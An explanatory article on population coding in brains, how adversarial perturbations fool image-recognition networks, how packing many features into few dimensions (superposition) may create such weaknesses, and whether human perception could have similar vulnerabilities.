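# Population coding in brains and whether biological minds have adversarial weaknesses

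## What are population codes and adversarial perturbations?

Population coding is the representation of information by the joint activity of many neurons. The brains of complex animals represent sensory signals and movements this way (Panzeri, Macke and colleagues, *Neural population coding*, 2015). Artificial neural networks, the programs behind modern image recognition, also spread information over many simple units. They have a well-documented weakness to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input that an attacker chooses, usually by computer search, to cause a wrong response. In an example from *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a network labels a photograph of a bear correctly but outputs "truck" after a faint change to the pixels. People still see a bear in the altered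 picture.

Human vision seems to be unaffected by adversarial perturbations, but for a long time the evidence was thin. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, reported the common view that such perturbations do not affect human perception, and added that nobody had yet checked thoroughly. Everyday experience is weak evidence, because a photograph can change in an astronomical number of ways and very few of them are adversarial. The brain may have no adversarial weaknesses, or it may have some that nobody has known where to look for.

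Elsayed and colleagues argue that if the brain resists adversarial attacks, this proves that a mechanism for resisting them exists, and engineers can look for a similar one. If the brain is vulnerable too, security researchers might do better to design systems that stay safe even though they contain fallible components.

### Neurons, tuning and activity space

A neuron sends signals as brief electrical pulses called spikes, and its firing rate is the number of spikes per second. Experimenters usually measure the rate by counting spikes in a short window after a picture appears. For instance, *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) counts spikes recorded from a monkey between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the picture appears, so 20 spikes would mean a rate of 200 per second.

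A tuning curve plots a neuron's firing rate against some property of the stimulus, such as the orientation of a line. The rate of a single neuron is ambiguous, because a neuron whose curve peaks at vertical may fire equally for lines leaning 20 degrees to the left and 20 degrees to the right. A second neuron whose curve peaks elsewhere can distinguish the two. More generally, Panzeri and colleagues write that neurons with well-separated curves extend the range of stimuli a population can represent, while neurons with different but overlapping curves sharpen distinctions where the curves overlap. They also warn against assuming that every neuron contributes, since in some recordings a small subset carried nearly all the information in the recorded population.

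If we plot the firing rate of one neuron on a horizontal axis and the rate of another on a vertical axis, each picture becomes a point on a plane. With a thousand neurons, each picture is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, called the activity space (or a small cloud of points, since rates vary from one showing to the next). Researchers usually model a feature, a property of the input that the population represents, as a direction in this space. More of the feature moves the point further along that direction.

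### How much can ten neurons represent?

Codes differ in how many neurons take part in representing one item. Take ten neurons and suppose that each is either on or off.

In a local code, each item has its own neuron, so ten neurons can represent ten items. Neuroscientists call such a cell a "grandmother cell", after the idea that one neuron might represent only one's grandmother. In a sparse code, only a small share of the neurons is active for any one item. If each item activates exactly two of the ten neurons, there are 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 possible pairs, so the code can represent 45 items. With three active neurons per item, it can represent 120. A dense code uses every pattern, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 items if the pattern with no active neurons is included. Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues (2019), in *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*, give the general rule for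 dense codes: N neurons with M distinguishable activity levels can represent M to the power N items. With three levels, ten neurons can represent 59,049 items.

Greater capacity brings a problem that Beyeler and colleagues call cross talk. In the dense code above, flipping any single neuron turns the pattern for one item into the pattern for another, so the error can't be detected from the result. In the local code, a single flip leaves either no active neurons or two, and neither pattern represents an item, so the error is detectable. However, the local code needs more neurons to represent the same number of items, and it can't generalise because the patterns for similar items share no active neurons.

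The two-neuron sparse code is an intermediate case. A single flip leaves one or three active neurons, which again match no item. But each item shares one of its neurons with 16 of the other 44, so a later stage that detects one item will also respond partially to those 16. This overlap causes interference between features, and it becomes unavoidable under superposition, where a system represents more features than it has dimensions.

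Brains do not seem to use a purely local code. Recordings from people have found single neurons that respond to different photographs of one celebrity and even to the written name, and journalists took these for grandmother cells. *The Value of Failure in Science*, a history of the grandmother cell idea, reports that Quian Quiroga, whose team made such recordings, does not believe these neurons are grandmother cells. A sparse code would produce much the same observation, because a neuron that helps represent a few dozen people will look devoted to one of them if the experimenter happens to show only that one.

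### From the retina to a readout

Light-sensitive cells in the retina turn light into neural signals. *Words as Visual Objects* describes how these signals travel to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station deep in the brain, and then to the primary visual cortex, V1. According to Beyeler and colleagues, 100 million light-sensitive cells feed 1 million optic nerve fibres, whose signals then spread to more than 100 million neurons in V1.

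The ventral stream, the pathway for recognising objects, runs from V1 through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Neurons in V1 respond to short line segments at particular orientations, and neurons towards the front of IT respond to whole objects or faces, according to *Computational modeling of the neural representation of object shape*. Activity in IT also distinguishes objects despite changes in position, size, pose and background, and *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* treats this as a key to fast object recognition.

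To find out what a population represents, researchers decode it, most simply with a linear readout. They multiply each neuron's firing rate by a weight and add up the results:

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_N r_N

A score above a threshold means one answer, and a score below it means the other. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, used this approach on face-selective neurons in the IT cortex of two monkeys. They trained classifiers, half of them strictly linear, to predict from the neurons' responses whether the monkey was looking at a human face or a monkey face. The classifiers were about 98% accurate on pictures not used in training.

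The weights define a direction in activity space, and the score measures how far along it the population's activity lies. A change in activity at right angles to the weights, however large, does not affect the score, while a modest change along the weights can move the score across the threshold. The final stage of an image-recognition network is also a linear readout, so Guo and colleagues loosely liken IT cortex to the network layer just before that stage. This lets experimenters compare single neurons with single network units.

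### How an attacker finds a perturbation

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the phenomenon in deep networks and coined the term "adversarial examples" for the altered inputs. They treated the search as an optimisation problem, looking for the smallest change r to an image x that would make the network assign a given wrong label l to x + r, while keeping every pixel value within its legal range. They found a change too slight to notice easily for every network and every image they studied.

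Random noise of the same size does much less damage than an adversarial perturbation. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a scale where black and white differ by 1) reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hard for people to read, but the network still labeled half of them correctly.

Most attacks since then rely on the gradient. A network turns an image into a probability for each label, and a slight change to any one pixel value shifts those probabilities slightly. Because the attacker has the network's equations, a single backward calculation yields the slope for every pixel value at once. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, use a common version, projected gradient descent, which repeats one update:

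δ ← Proj_ε [ δ + η ∇L( f(x + δ), y ) ]

Here δ is the perturbation so far, f is the network, y is the correct label and L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from y. The attacker computes the slopes ∇L, takes a step of size η in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and then shrinks δ back to the permitted size ε if it exceeds it. Gaziv and colleagues ran between 200 and 2,000 such steps per image. This attack is untargeted, because any wrong answer counts as a success. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired wrong label and takes steps that lower the loss, which moves the network's output toward that label.

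*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses weighted sums to give a simple account of how changes too small to see can add up to a different answer. Suppose that a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, where every weight has size m but some are positive and some negative. An attacker who raises each value by ε where its weight is positive, and lowers it by ε where its weight is negative, increases the score by εmn, because every contribution has the same sign. If the signs of the changes were random, most contributions would cancel and the score would typically change by only about εm√n. The attacker's change is therefore larger by a factor of about √n, which is about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels (n = 150,528).

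Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common deep networks, though not single weighted sums, are close enough to linear for the reasoning to apply. As evidence, they showed that a single step along the signs of the gradient made one network mislabel 89.4% of the digits in a test set.

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has designed to cause a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues point out that the change to the input need not be invisible and the network's answer need not differ from a person's, though people often assume otherwise. Either requirement would rule out adversarial examples for people by definition, although what should count as one for a human observer remains in dispute.

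The usual defence is adversarial training, which computes new perturbations against a network as it learns and trains it to label the perturbed inputs correctly. A network trained this way is called robust, and one without this training is called standard. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error rate on perturbed inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%.

### Why brains allow only transfer attacks

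The attacks described so far are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network's design and all its weights, and can compute exact slopes. A transfer attack doesn't require this knowledge of the target. The attacker computes a perturbation on a substitute system and tries it on the target.

A perturbation made to fool one network can also fool another, though the effect is often weak. Szegedy and colleagues perturbed images of digits so that one small network misclassified all of them. A somewhat larger network of the same type mislabelled 6.6% of these images, but it made no errors on images with random noise nearly twice as strong. Attackers can raise the success rate by optimising a perturbation against several networks at once, since one that fools five networks is more likely to fool a sixth.

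Attacks on a brain have to rely on transfer, because nobody has a complete set of equations for a living visual system and so nobody can compute its gradient. Measuring the gradient one pixel value at a time is too slow. Guo and colleagues showed their monkey about five pictures per second in sessions that lasted five hours on average. At that rate, showing every possible one-value change to a 224 by 224 colour picture just once would take more than eight hours and yield one very noisy estimate of the gradient, enough for one step of one attack. Random sampling of perturbations is quicker but will almost always miss the worst case, as the weighted sum illustrates. Experimenters therefore attack a substitute, either an ordinary image-recognition network or one they have fitted to recorded neurons, and then show the resulting pictures to the animal or person.

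A picture that changes a monkey's neural responses or a person's judgement shows a real sensitivity, but one that fails to do so may only show that the substitute was poor. Guo and colleagues therefore treat their measurements on neurons as lower bounds on sensitivity. For the same reason, comparing a full-access attack on a network with a transfer attack on a person will exaggerate the person's resistance. Gaziv and colleagues instead compare people with a second network of the same design, trained separately, so that both face a transfer attack.

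### One scale for all the experiments

Studies limit the size of a perturbation in different ways, so readers need to convert the numbers before comparing them. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value. The L2 norm is the overall length of the perturbation, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. Some neuroscientists report the mean squared error, which is the average of those squared changes, usually with pixel values from 0 to 255.

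A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, each scaled here from 0 to 1. If every value changes by the same amount a, the L2 norm of the change is a × √150,528, or about 388a.

| Change to the image | Arithmetic | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel from black to white | √(1² + 1² + 1²) | 1.73 |
| Every value by 2/255 | 388 × 2/255 | 3.0 |
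| Mean squared error of 200 | 388 × √200 / 255 | 21.5 |
| Mean squared error of 800 | 388 × √800 / 255 | 43 |
| Every value by 32/255 | 388 × 32/255 | 48.7 |
| Whole image from black to white | 388 × 1 | 388 |

An L∞ limit of 32/255 therefore allows an L2 norm of up to 48.7, which a perturbation reaches only if it changes every value by the full 32/255.

Gaziv and colleagues give some reference points for perturbation size. Two photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures used to train and test networks, are typically about 130 apart. People can still recognize objects after random changes of up to about 30. Adversarial training commonly uses perturbations of size 3, and most research on the robustness of networks stays below 10, according to Guo and colleagues.

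The conversions hold only for this image size. At 256 by 256 pixels, which Veerabadran and colleagues used in most of their experiments, the factor of 388 becomes 443, and a limit of 32/255 allows an L2 norm of 55.6. The conversions also depend on colour. Yuan and colleagues tested mean squared errors from 200 to 800, but their pictures had one grey value per pixel, and by their own formula 800 corresponds to an L2 norm of about 24.8. The figure of 43 comes from counting the same grey change three times, once for each colour channel.

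The L2 norm also doesn't determine how visible a change is. A change with an L2 norm of 1.73 can be a single white dot on a black background, or a shift of about one brightness level out of 255 in every value of the picture, which is far harder to notice.

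## How can packing many features into few neurons expose a network to attack?

A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of D dimensions has room for only D directions at right angles to one another, so some features must overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, suggested that attackers could exploit this overlap. An ordinary image contains only a few of the features that a network can represent, so the interference between overlapping features stays small, but an attacker can choose an input on which the interference adds up.

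### Overlap and interference

Suppose that a network represents M features, and that each feature i has its own direction v_i in activity space, an arrow of length 1. If an input contains the features in amounts a₁, a₂ and so on, the activity h is the sum of the arrows, each scaled by its amount:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_M v_M

A later stage reads feature j by measuring how far h extends along v_j. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the result as

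readout of j = a_j + Σ_{i ≠ j} a_i (v_i · v_j)

where v_i · v_j is the overlap between two directions. It is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The term a_j is the amount of feature j that is really in the input, and the sum is interference.

If a network represents 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, a typical overlap between two features has a size of about 0.03, even in the best arrangement. When a natural input contains ten features, each in amount 1, the interference on any other feature j is at most about 0.3, and usually nearer 0.1 because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. An attacker could instead change each of the 9,999 features other than j by only 0.01, upward where its overlap with j is positive and downward where it is negative. The readout of j would then rise by 9,999 × 0.03 × 0.01, or about 3, which is three times the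 signal from j when it is fully present. The attacker's change has an overall length of 1, while the natural input has a length of √10, or about 3.2.

The arithmetic resembles the weighted sum of pixel values that Goodfellow and colleagues used, in which many tiny contributions have the same sign, but here the contributions come from features unrelated to the one the later stage reads. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think this is why adversarial perturbations look like noise to people.

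### Five features in two dimensions

In a smaller case that can be worked by hand, five directions point from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners, 72 degrees apart. Each direction has an overlap of cos 72° = 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and cos 144° = −0.81 with the other two.

Elhage and colleagues found that a network learned this arrangement during training. The network had to compress five features into two hidden units (the units between input and output) and then reconstruct them. When most inputs contained most of the features, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five as a pentagon.

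Suppose an attacker wants to raise the readout of feature 1 and can change the amounts of all five features, up or down, as long as the overall length of the change is at most 1. If every feature had its own dimension, only feature 1 would affect the readout, so the attacker would change only that feature and raise the readout by 1. In the pentagon, the other four features also affect the readout. For a change of fixed length, the readout rises most when the changes are proportional to the overlaps. The attacker therefore changes each feature by its overlap divided by the overall length of the five overlaps, which is √(1² + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = √(5/2) ≈ 1.58.

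| Feature | Overlap with feature 1 | Attacker's change | Effect on the readout | Share of the squared perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 4% |
| 3 | −0.81 | −0.51 | 0.41 | 26% |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.51 | 0.41 | 26% |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 4% |

Before rounding, the effects add up to 1.58, so the readout moves 1.58 times as far as it would without sharing. Only 40% of the squared perturbation falls on feature 1. The other 60% falls on unrelated features, mostly features 3 and 4, which point away from feature 1 and which the attacker lowers.

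The calculation extends to any number of evenly spread directions. Directions are evenly spread if, for any arrow of length 1, the squares of its overlaps with all M directions add up to M/D. The direction of feature 1 is such an arrow, so an attacker can move that feature's readout √(M/D) times as far as without sharing, and a fraction 1 − D/M of the squared perturbation falls on other features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out a classical result that no arrangement of unit-length directions has a smaller total of squared overlaps than an even one. A network can protect some features by arranging its directions unevenly, but only by exposing others more.

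The factor grows slowly because it is the square root of the number of features per dimension. ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, reads 1,000 classes from 512 dimensions, as Stevinson and colleagues point out. If its class directions were evenly spread arrows of equal length, the factor would be √(1000/512), or about 1.4. A factor of ten would take 100 features per dimension. The calculation also assumes that the attacker can change every feature separately and equally easily. An attacker on an image network can only change pixel values, which may make some combinations of features easy to produce and others impossible.

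### What a threshold changes

The readouts so far include all the interference. Most networks instead add a constant, called a bias, and then apply a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. If only feature 1 is present, in amount 1, the pentagon's five readouts are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU alone would remove the two negative values, and a bias of −0.31 also removes the two small positive ones. This leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the rest, which is correct except for the scale.

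The bias gives absent features some protection but makes present ones easier to erase. On an empty input, an attacker has to raise the readout of feature 1 above 0.31 before it appears in the output, which takes a perturbation of length 0.2. When feature 1 is present, it disappears from the output once its readout has fallen by 0.69, which takes a perturbation of length 0.69/1.58 = 0.44. The network then misses feature 1 even though the input still contains it in amount 0.72.

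Some combinations of features cause errors despite the threshold, without any fine tuning. If features 2 and 5, the two neighbours of feature 1, are both present in amount 1 and feature 1 is absent, their interference raises feature 1's readout to 0.62, and each lowers the other's to 0.19. After the bias and the ReLU, the output contains feature 1 and neither of the features that are present. If each feature occurs independently in 5% of inputs, two or more of the five occur together in only about 2% of inputs, so such mistakes add little to the average error that training reduces, but an attacker can search for them. If all five features are present in equal amounts, the arrows cancel and the activity is the same as for an empty input, so no readout can distinguish the two inputs.

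In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) studied when a ReLU with a suitable bias can recover exactly which features are on, if each feature is either on or off. They proved that with M features in D dimensions, well-spread directions and randomly chosen sets, recovery almost always succeeds for sets of up to the order of D/log M features. If recovery has to succeed for every possible set, the limit falls to the order of √D. For one very even arrangement of 50 features in 25 dimensions, their formula guarantees recovery only for sets of up to three features, although they show a set of six that is recovered correctly. The theorems concern which features are on, not small changes to an image, but they explain how a network can be right on almost every natural input and still fail on other inputs.

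### Tests in small networks

Elhage and colleagues tested the link to attacks by training small networks on data of varying sparsity and attacking each one with perturbations up to a tenth as long as the average input. Gradient attacks worked badly on very sparse data, because the ReLUs output zero 99% of the time and so gave no slope to follow. They therefore calculated the best attack on each feature directly from the weights. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. We would expect this from the pentagon calculation if vulnerability means squared error, because the shift in a readout grows with the square root of the number of features per dimension, and so the squared shift grows in proportion to the number itself.

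They hesitated to say how much of this carries over to real networks, partly because there are good explanations of adversarial examples that don't involve superposition. But they noted that superposition would account for several known facts. For instance, robust networks tend to be less accurate on ordinary inputs, which makes sense if they have to give up features to become robust.

Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features and 20 hidden units, using a gradient attack and adding a little noise first to get around missing gradients. They trained 30 networks on data ranging from fully dense to 90% sparse. Vulnerability again rose with the number of features per dimension, except that it dropped when the features settled into opposite pairs. They have no explanation for the drop, but it suggests that the features' arrangement matters as well as their number.

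Gorton and Lewis also tested whether training a network to resist attacks reduces overlap between its features, as it should if overlap makes networks vulnerable. They trained new networks on an equal mixture of clean and perturbed inputs, and these robust networks packed fewer features into each dimension than standard networks trained on equally sparse data. When they compared the overlaps in one standard and one robust network, the standard one had about twice as much interference between features. Matching the sparsity also helps with a weakness of the earlier experiments, which varied superposition by varying the data and so changed the inputs under attack too. Some robust networks resisted attack better than their number of features per dimension would predict, which is further evidence that the arrangement of features matters.

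Stevinson and colleagues designed a task in which they could check whether an attack had caused a real error. Every input lists pieces of evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. After perturbing an input, the researchers can recompute the correct answer, which is impossible with a photograph. They count an attack as successful only if the network's answer changes and the correct answer stays the same. The network passes the evidence through a hidden layer with fewer units than classes, yet still answers more than 95% of unperturbed inputs correctly.

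The best way to change this network's answer from A to B is to change each piece of evidence in proportion to how much its class direction overlaps with B's direction minus A's. Projected gradient descent found perturbations close to this prediction, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random perturbations scored 0.

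The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The network is linear, so its gradient points in the predicted direction whether or not the classes share dimensions, and any competent attack should find it. Shi and colleagues likewise caution that the formula alone doesn't show superposition to be the source of the vulnerability. The control experiments are more convincing:

- With as many hidden units as classes, the network learned directions at right angles to one another, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any perturbation size. In such a network, changing the answer means changing which class really has the most evidence.
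- With the number of hidden units fixed, accuracy under attack fell steadily as the researchers added classes.
- When they forced one class direction to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes left the evidence for that class unchanged.

The same experiments suggest why attacks transfer between networks. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting points and tried attacks made for one on another. When the inputs were statistically independent, 5% of the attacks transferred. This rose to 33% when inputs tended to occur in pairs, and to 98% when every class tended to occur with its neighbours in a ring. Independent data allow many equally good arrangements of the features, and different training runs settle on different ones, so interference that helps an attack on one network can hinder it on another. Strong correlations leave little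 room for more than one good arrangement. If this explanation is right, a transfer attack can fail on a network or brain that is full of interference, because its features are packed differently from those of the network the attack was made for.

### Tests in image-recognition networks

Nobody has a full list of the features in a real image network, so researchers can't read the overlaps directly from the weights. Stevinson and colleagues avoided this problem by studying only the last layer, where each class has a known direction. They used vision transformers, networks that divide a picture into patches and combine information across them, and inserted a narrow layer just before the final readout. They then attacked the networks by changing each pixel value by up to 2/255. For each successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation changed each class's score and compared this with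 the pattern predicted from the overlaps in the last layer. They left out the original class and the class the network switched to, because an attack changes those two scores by design.

The results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, were as follows.

| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Accuracy on clean images | Average size of overlap | Correlation between predicted and actual pattern |
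|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.12 | 0.16 |

In one example, a perturbation that made a network label a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". With 100 classes, the correlation was lower and fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100 dimensions.

The correlation is high partly because all ten scores depend on only two numbers, so an attack that moves those numbers towards "car" has to move the other scores in a fixed pattern. More importantly, the table describes the pattern of successful attacks, not how often attacks succeed. With ten dimensions the classes hardly overlap, but attacks still succeeded, mostly by acting on the original class and the new one. Shi and colleagues note that the CIFAR-10 networks had low accuracy under attack, and that it was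 roughly the same however narrow the last layer was. Widening that layer therefore removed most of the interference between classes but did little for robustness.

The narrow layer is artificial, but ordinary training can have a similar effect. Weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's weights small, also confines activity to fewer dimensions. In vision transformers without an inserted layer, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variance from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

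Gorton and Lewis looked for superposition deeper inside a real network. They used versions of ResNet-18 that other researchers had trained against perturbations of L2 size 0, 1, 3 or 5. Since they couldn't count features directly, they trained sparse autoencoders on the activity in each network. A sparse autoencoder is a second, wider network that learns to rebuild activity by combining a few directions from a large set, and researchers often treat those directions as estimates of the features. It should rebuild activity less accurately when more features share the same dimensions. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity of more robust networks more accurately when allowed the same number of active directions, which is consistent with less superposition in those networks.

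Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of another change that would reduce the autoencoders' error. But adversarial training might simplify activity in some way that has little to do with overlap, and Shi and colleagues count untested alternatives of this kind as a limit on the result. A further measurement is also open to other explanations. In the last stage of the network, a clean image activated about 126 of the autoencoder's directions on average, compared with 128 for an image perturbed by a weaker, single-step attack and about 351 for one perturbed by a multi-step attack. An attack on many overlapping features should produce an increase like the one from the multi-step attack, but an image that disrupts the network for any other reason might also activate many features.

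Researchers can make a real network robust and look for signs of reduced superposition. But Gorton and Lewis had no method for reducing superposition in a real network to see whether that made it robust.

### When adversarial training adds features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition, and found that it doesn't. They too relied on sparse autoencoders, but they measured the number of "effective features". If p_i is the share of total activity that belongs to feature i, then

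F = e^H, where H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

If four features have equal shares of the activity, the effective number of features, F, is 4. If one feature has 97% of the activity and three others have 1% each, F is only about 1.2. The researchers divide F by the number of neurons to measure superposition, and a ratio above 1 means that some interference is unavoidable. In small networks where they knew the true amount of superposition, the autoencoders' estimates correlated with it at 0.94.

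They then applied adversarial training of varying strength to several types of network trained on pictures of digits, clothes and everyday objects. When a network had to tell only two classes apart, adversarial training increased the number of effective features, in some cases doubling it. With ten classes, the number often fell, by as much as 60%. The effect also depended on network size. Networks with one layer of 8 hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained features even with ten classes.

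Bereska and colleagues describe two regimes. In the abundance regime, the task is easy for the size of the network, so the network has room to add features that help it withstand attacks. In the scarcity regime, the task uses most of the network's capacity, so the network becomes robust by keeping fewer features, perhaps with less overlap. Both regimes can occur in one network. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features and the late layers gained up to four times as many. When the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width, the late layers no longer gained features.

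The two regimes may also explain why Gorton and Lewis saw signs of reduced superposition in the same type of network. Their network had to learn the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a much harder task than the ten classes of CIFAR-10, so it might belong to the scarcity regime. Nobody has tested this, and the two teams used different measures. Some results also don't fully fit the two regimes. Weak adversarial training sometimes increased the number of features where strong training reduced it, and some networks had fewer effective features with two classes than with three.

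The finding rules out a simple rule that robust networks have fewer features. It is weaker evidence against the idea that interference causes vulnerability, because F counts features but doesn't measure how they are arranged. A wide network on an easy task could double its effective features and still have more neurons than features, so the extra features need not interfere with anything. A network could also add features while moving the most important directions further apart. Bereska and colleagues leave the causal question open and propose experiments that would limit superposition directly and then measure robustness.

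### Are single neurons less mixed than researchers thought?

One reason to believe in superposition was that single neurons in artificial networks often seem to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers may have overestimated how common this is. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers of language models give as sparse a description of the network's features as sparse autoencoders do. They used this result to build a method for tracing a model's computations through individual neurons.

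This finding weakens the argument that mixed neurons are evidence of superposition. That argument was never very strong, because neurons can be mixed without superposition. Shi and colleagues give an example with two features that each have their own neuron. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and a later stage can separate them perfectly.

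A neuron can look clean, as if it represented only one feature, even in a network that packs many features into few neurons. If one feature makes a neuron's activity positive and another makes it negative, the two share one dimension, the opposite-pair arrangement that Elhage and colleagues found in their small networks. Such a neuron looks clean to anyone who counts its positive and negative activity as separate cases. Sparse features also rarely occur together, so even a neuron that represents two of them will look clean on almost any single input. A neuron that mainly represents one feature may also respond weakly to many others, and an attacker can exploit very small overlaps if there are enough of them.

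Even if each neuron represented only one feature, features could still interfere elsewhere in the network. In the vision transformers that Stevinson and colleagues trained, each MLP layer has 1,536 neurons that all send their output to the same 384 dimensions, so at least some of their output directions must overlap.

The result from Arora and colleagues counts against the stronger claim that features in these layers are too entangled to separate. If most features have their own neuron, interference there may be too weak to explain much of a network's vulnerability. But the evidence comes from language models, and nearly all the attack experiments used image networks or toy tasks. It would help to know whether image networks are harder to fool when their neurons each respond to fewer features.

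### A sufficient cause, but not a necessary one

The small networks are good evidence that superposition is sufficient for adversarial weaknesses. Adding overlap made them easier to attack, and in the task Stevinson and colleagues designed, removing it stopped every attack from succeeding. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient, and say explicitly that it isn't necessary.

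A model can be vulnerable to attack without packing features together. The weighted sum of pixel values from Goodfellow and colleagues has only one output, so there is nothing to pack, but an attacker can still shift that output hundreds of times further than random noise of the same size would. The vision transformers with ten dimensions for ten classes are weaker evidence for this, because features in their earlier layers may still interfere. Other explanations of adversarial examples start from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or from patterns in the training data, and they could be true alongside the packing explanation.

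We don't know how much superposition contributes to adversarial weakness in a full-sized network. A factor of 1.4 in the last layer of ResNet-18 is far too small to explain why adversarial perturbations do so much more damage than noise. Gorton and Lewis argue that errors accumulate, because interference in one layer becomes part of the input to the next. If ten layers each multiplied the effect of a perturbation by 1.4, and an attacker could exploit all of them at once, the effect would grow about 29-fold. Nobody has measured whether real attacks come close to that. If we found that brains pack features together, we would have a good reason to look for adversarial weaknesses in them, but we couldn't judge from that finding how serious the weaknesses are until someone can reduce superposition in a large network without changing much else.

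## Must every perceiver with limited capacity have adversarial weaknesses?

Interference between features is one possible cause of adversarial weakness, but some general arguments for such weakness don't depend on how a perceiver represents features. They start from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, the number of parameters a learner can adjust, or the patterns in the data it learns from. If the premises of these arguments hold for brains, people and animals must have adversarial weaknesses however their neurons represent features.

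### Errors close to noisy pictures

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, traced adversarial examples to a more ordinary mistake that image-recognition networks make, which is mislabeling some pictures that contain random noise. Any system that makes this mistake must also mislabel pictures very close to most noisy ones.

Take a picture that a classifier labels correctly and add Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel value by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with its 150,528 values, the noise has an overall length of about 388σ. Suppose that the classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy versions. A classical theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, then limits how far the noisy versions can be from the classifier's errors:

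median distance to the nearest error ≤ −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction μ of the area to its left. For an error rate of 1% it is −2.33, so at least half of the noisy pictures lie within 2.33σ of an error, about 1/167 of the length of the noise. Cutting the error rate to one in a million raises this limit only to 4.75σ.

Errors are as far as possible from typical noisy pictures when a flat boundary separates them from the correct answers. The noise has a standard deviation of only σ along any one direction, so a flat boundary that cuts off 1% of the noisy pictures lies 2.33σ from the original picture. The noise's total length of 388σ comes from small shifts in 150,528 directions, and nearly all of that length runs parallel to the boundary.

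This reasoning isn't specific to networks. With σ = 0.1, the noise has a length of about 39, more than the 30 or so that people can tolerate, so people would probably mislabel at least 1% of pictures with this much noise. If so, half of all pictures with this much noise are within 0.23 of a picture that people mislabel. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes a picture by more than seven times that distance.

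However, the theorem requires a fixed set of pictures that the classifier gets wrong. A network normally gives the same answer to the same picture every time, but a person may not. If someone errs on 1% of trials because their attention lapses, there may be no picture they usually get wrong. The argument therefore applies to people only to the extent that their mistakes depend on the picture.

### Why clean pictures are different

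The inequality applies to typical noisy pictures, not to the clean original. Imagine a classifier that is right when the length of the noise is below a cutoff and wrong when it is above, with the cutoff set so that it errs 1% of the time. The length of the noise hardly varies (its standard deviation is about 0.7σ), so the cutoff is at about 390σ. A typical noisy picture is only 1.6σ from an error, while the clean picture is 390σ from one. This classifier is consistent with the theorem and has no adversarial weakness on the clean picture.

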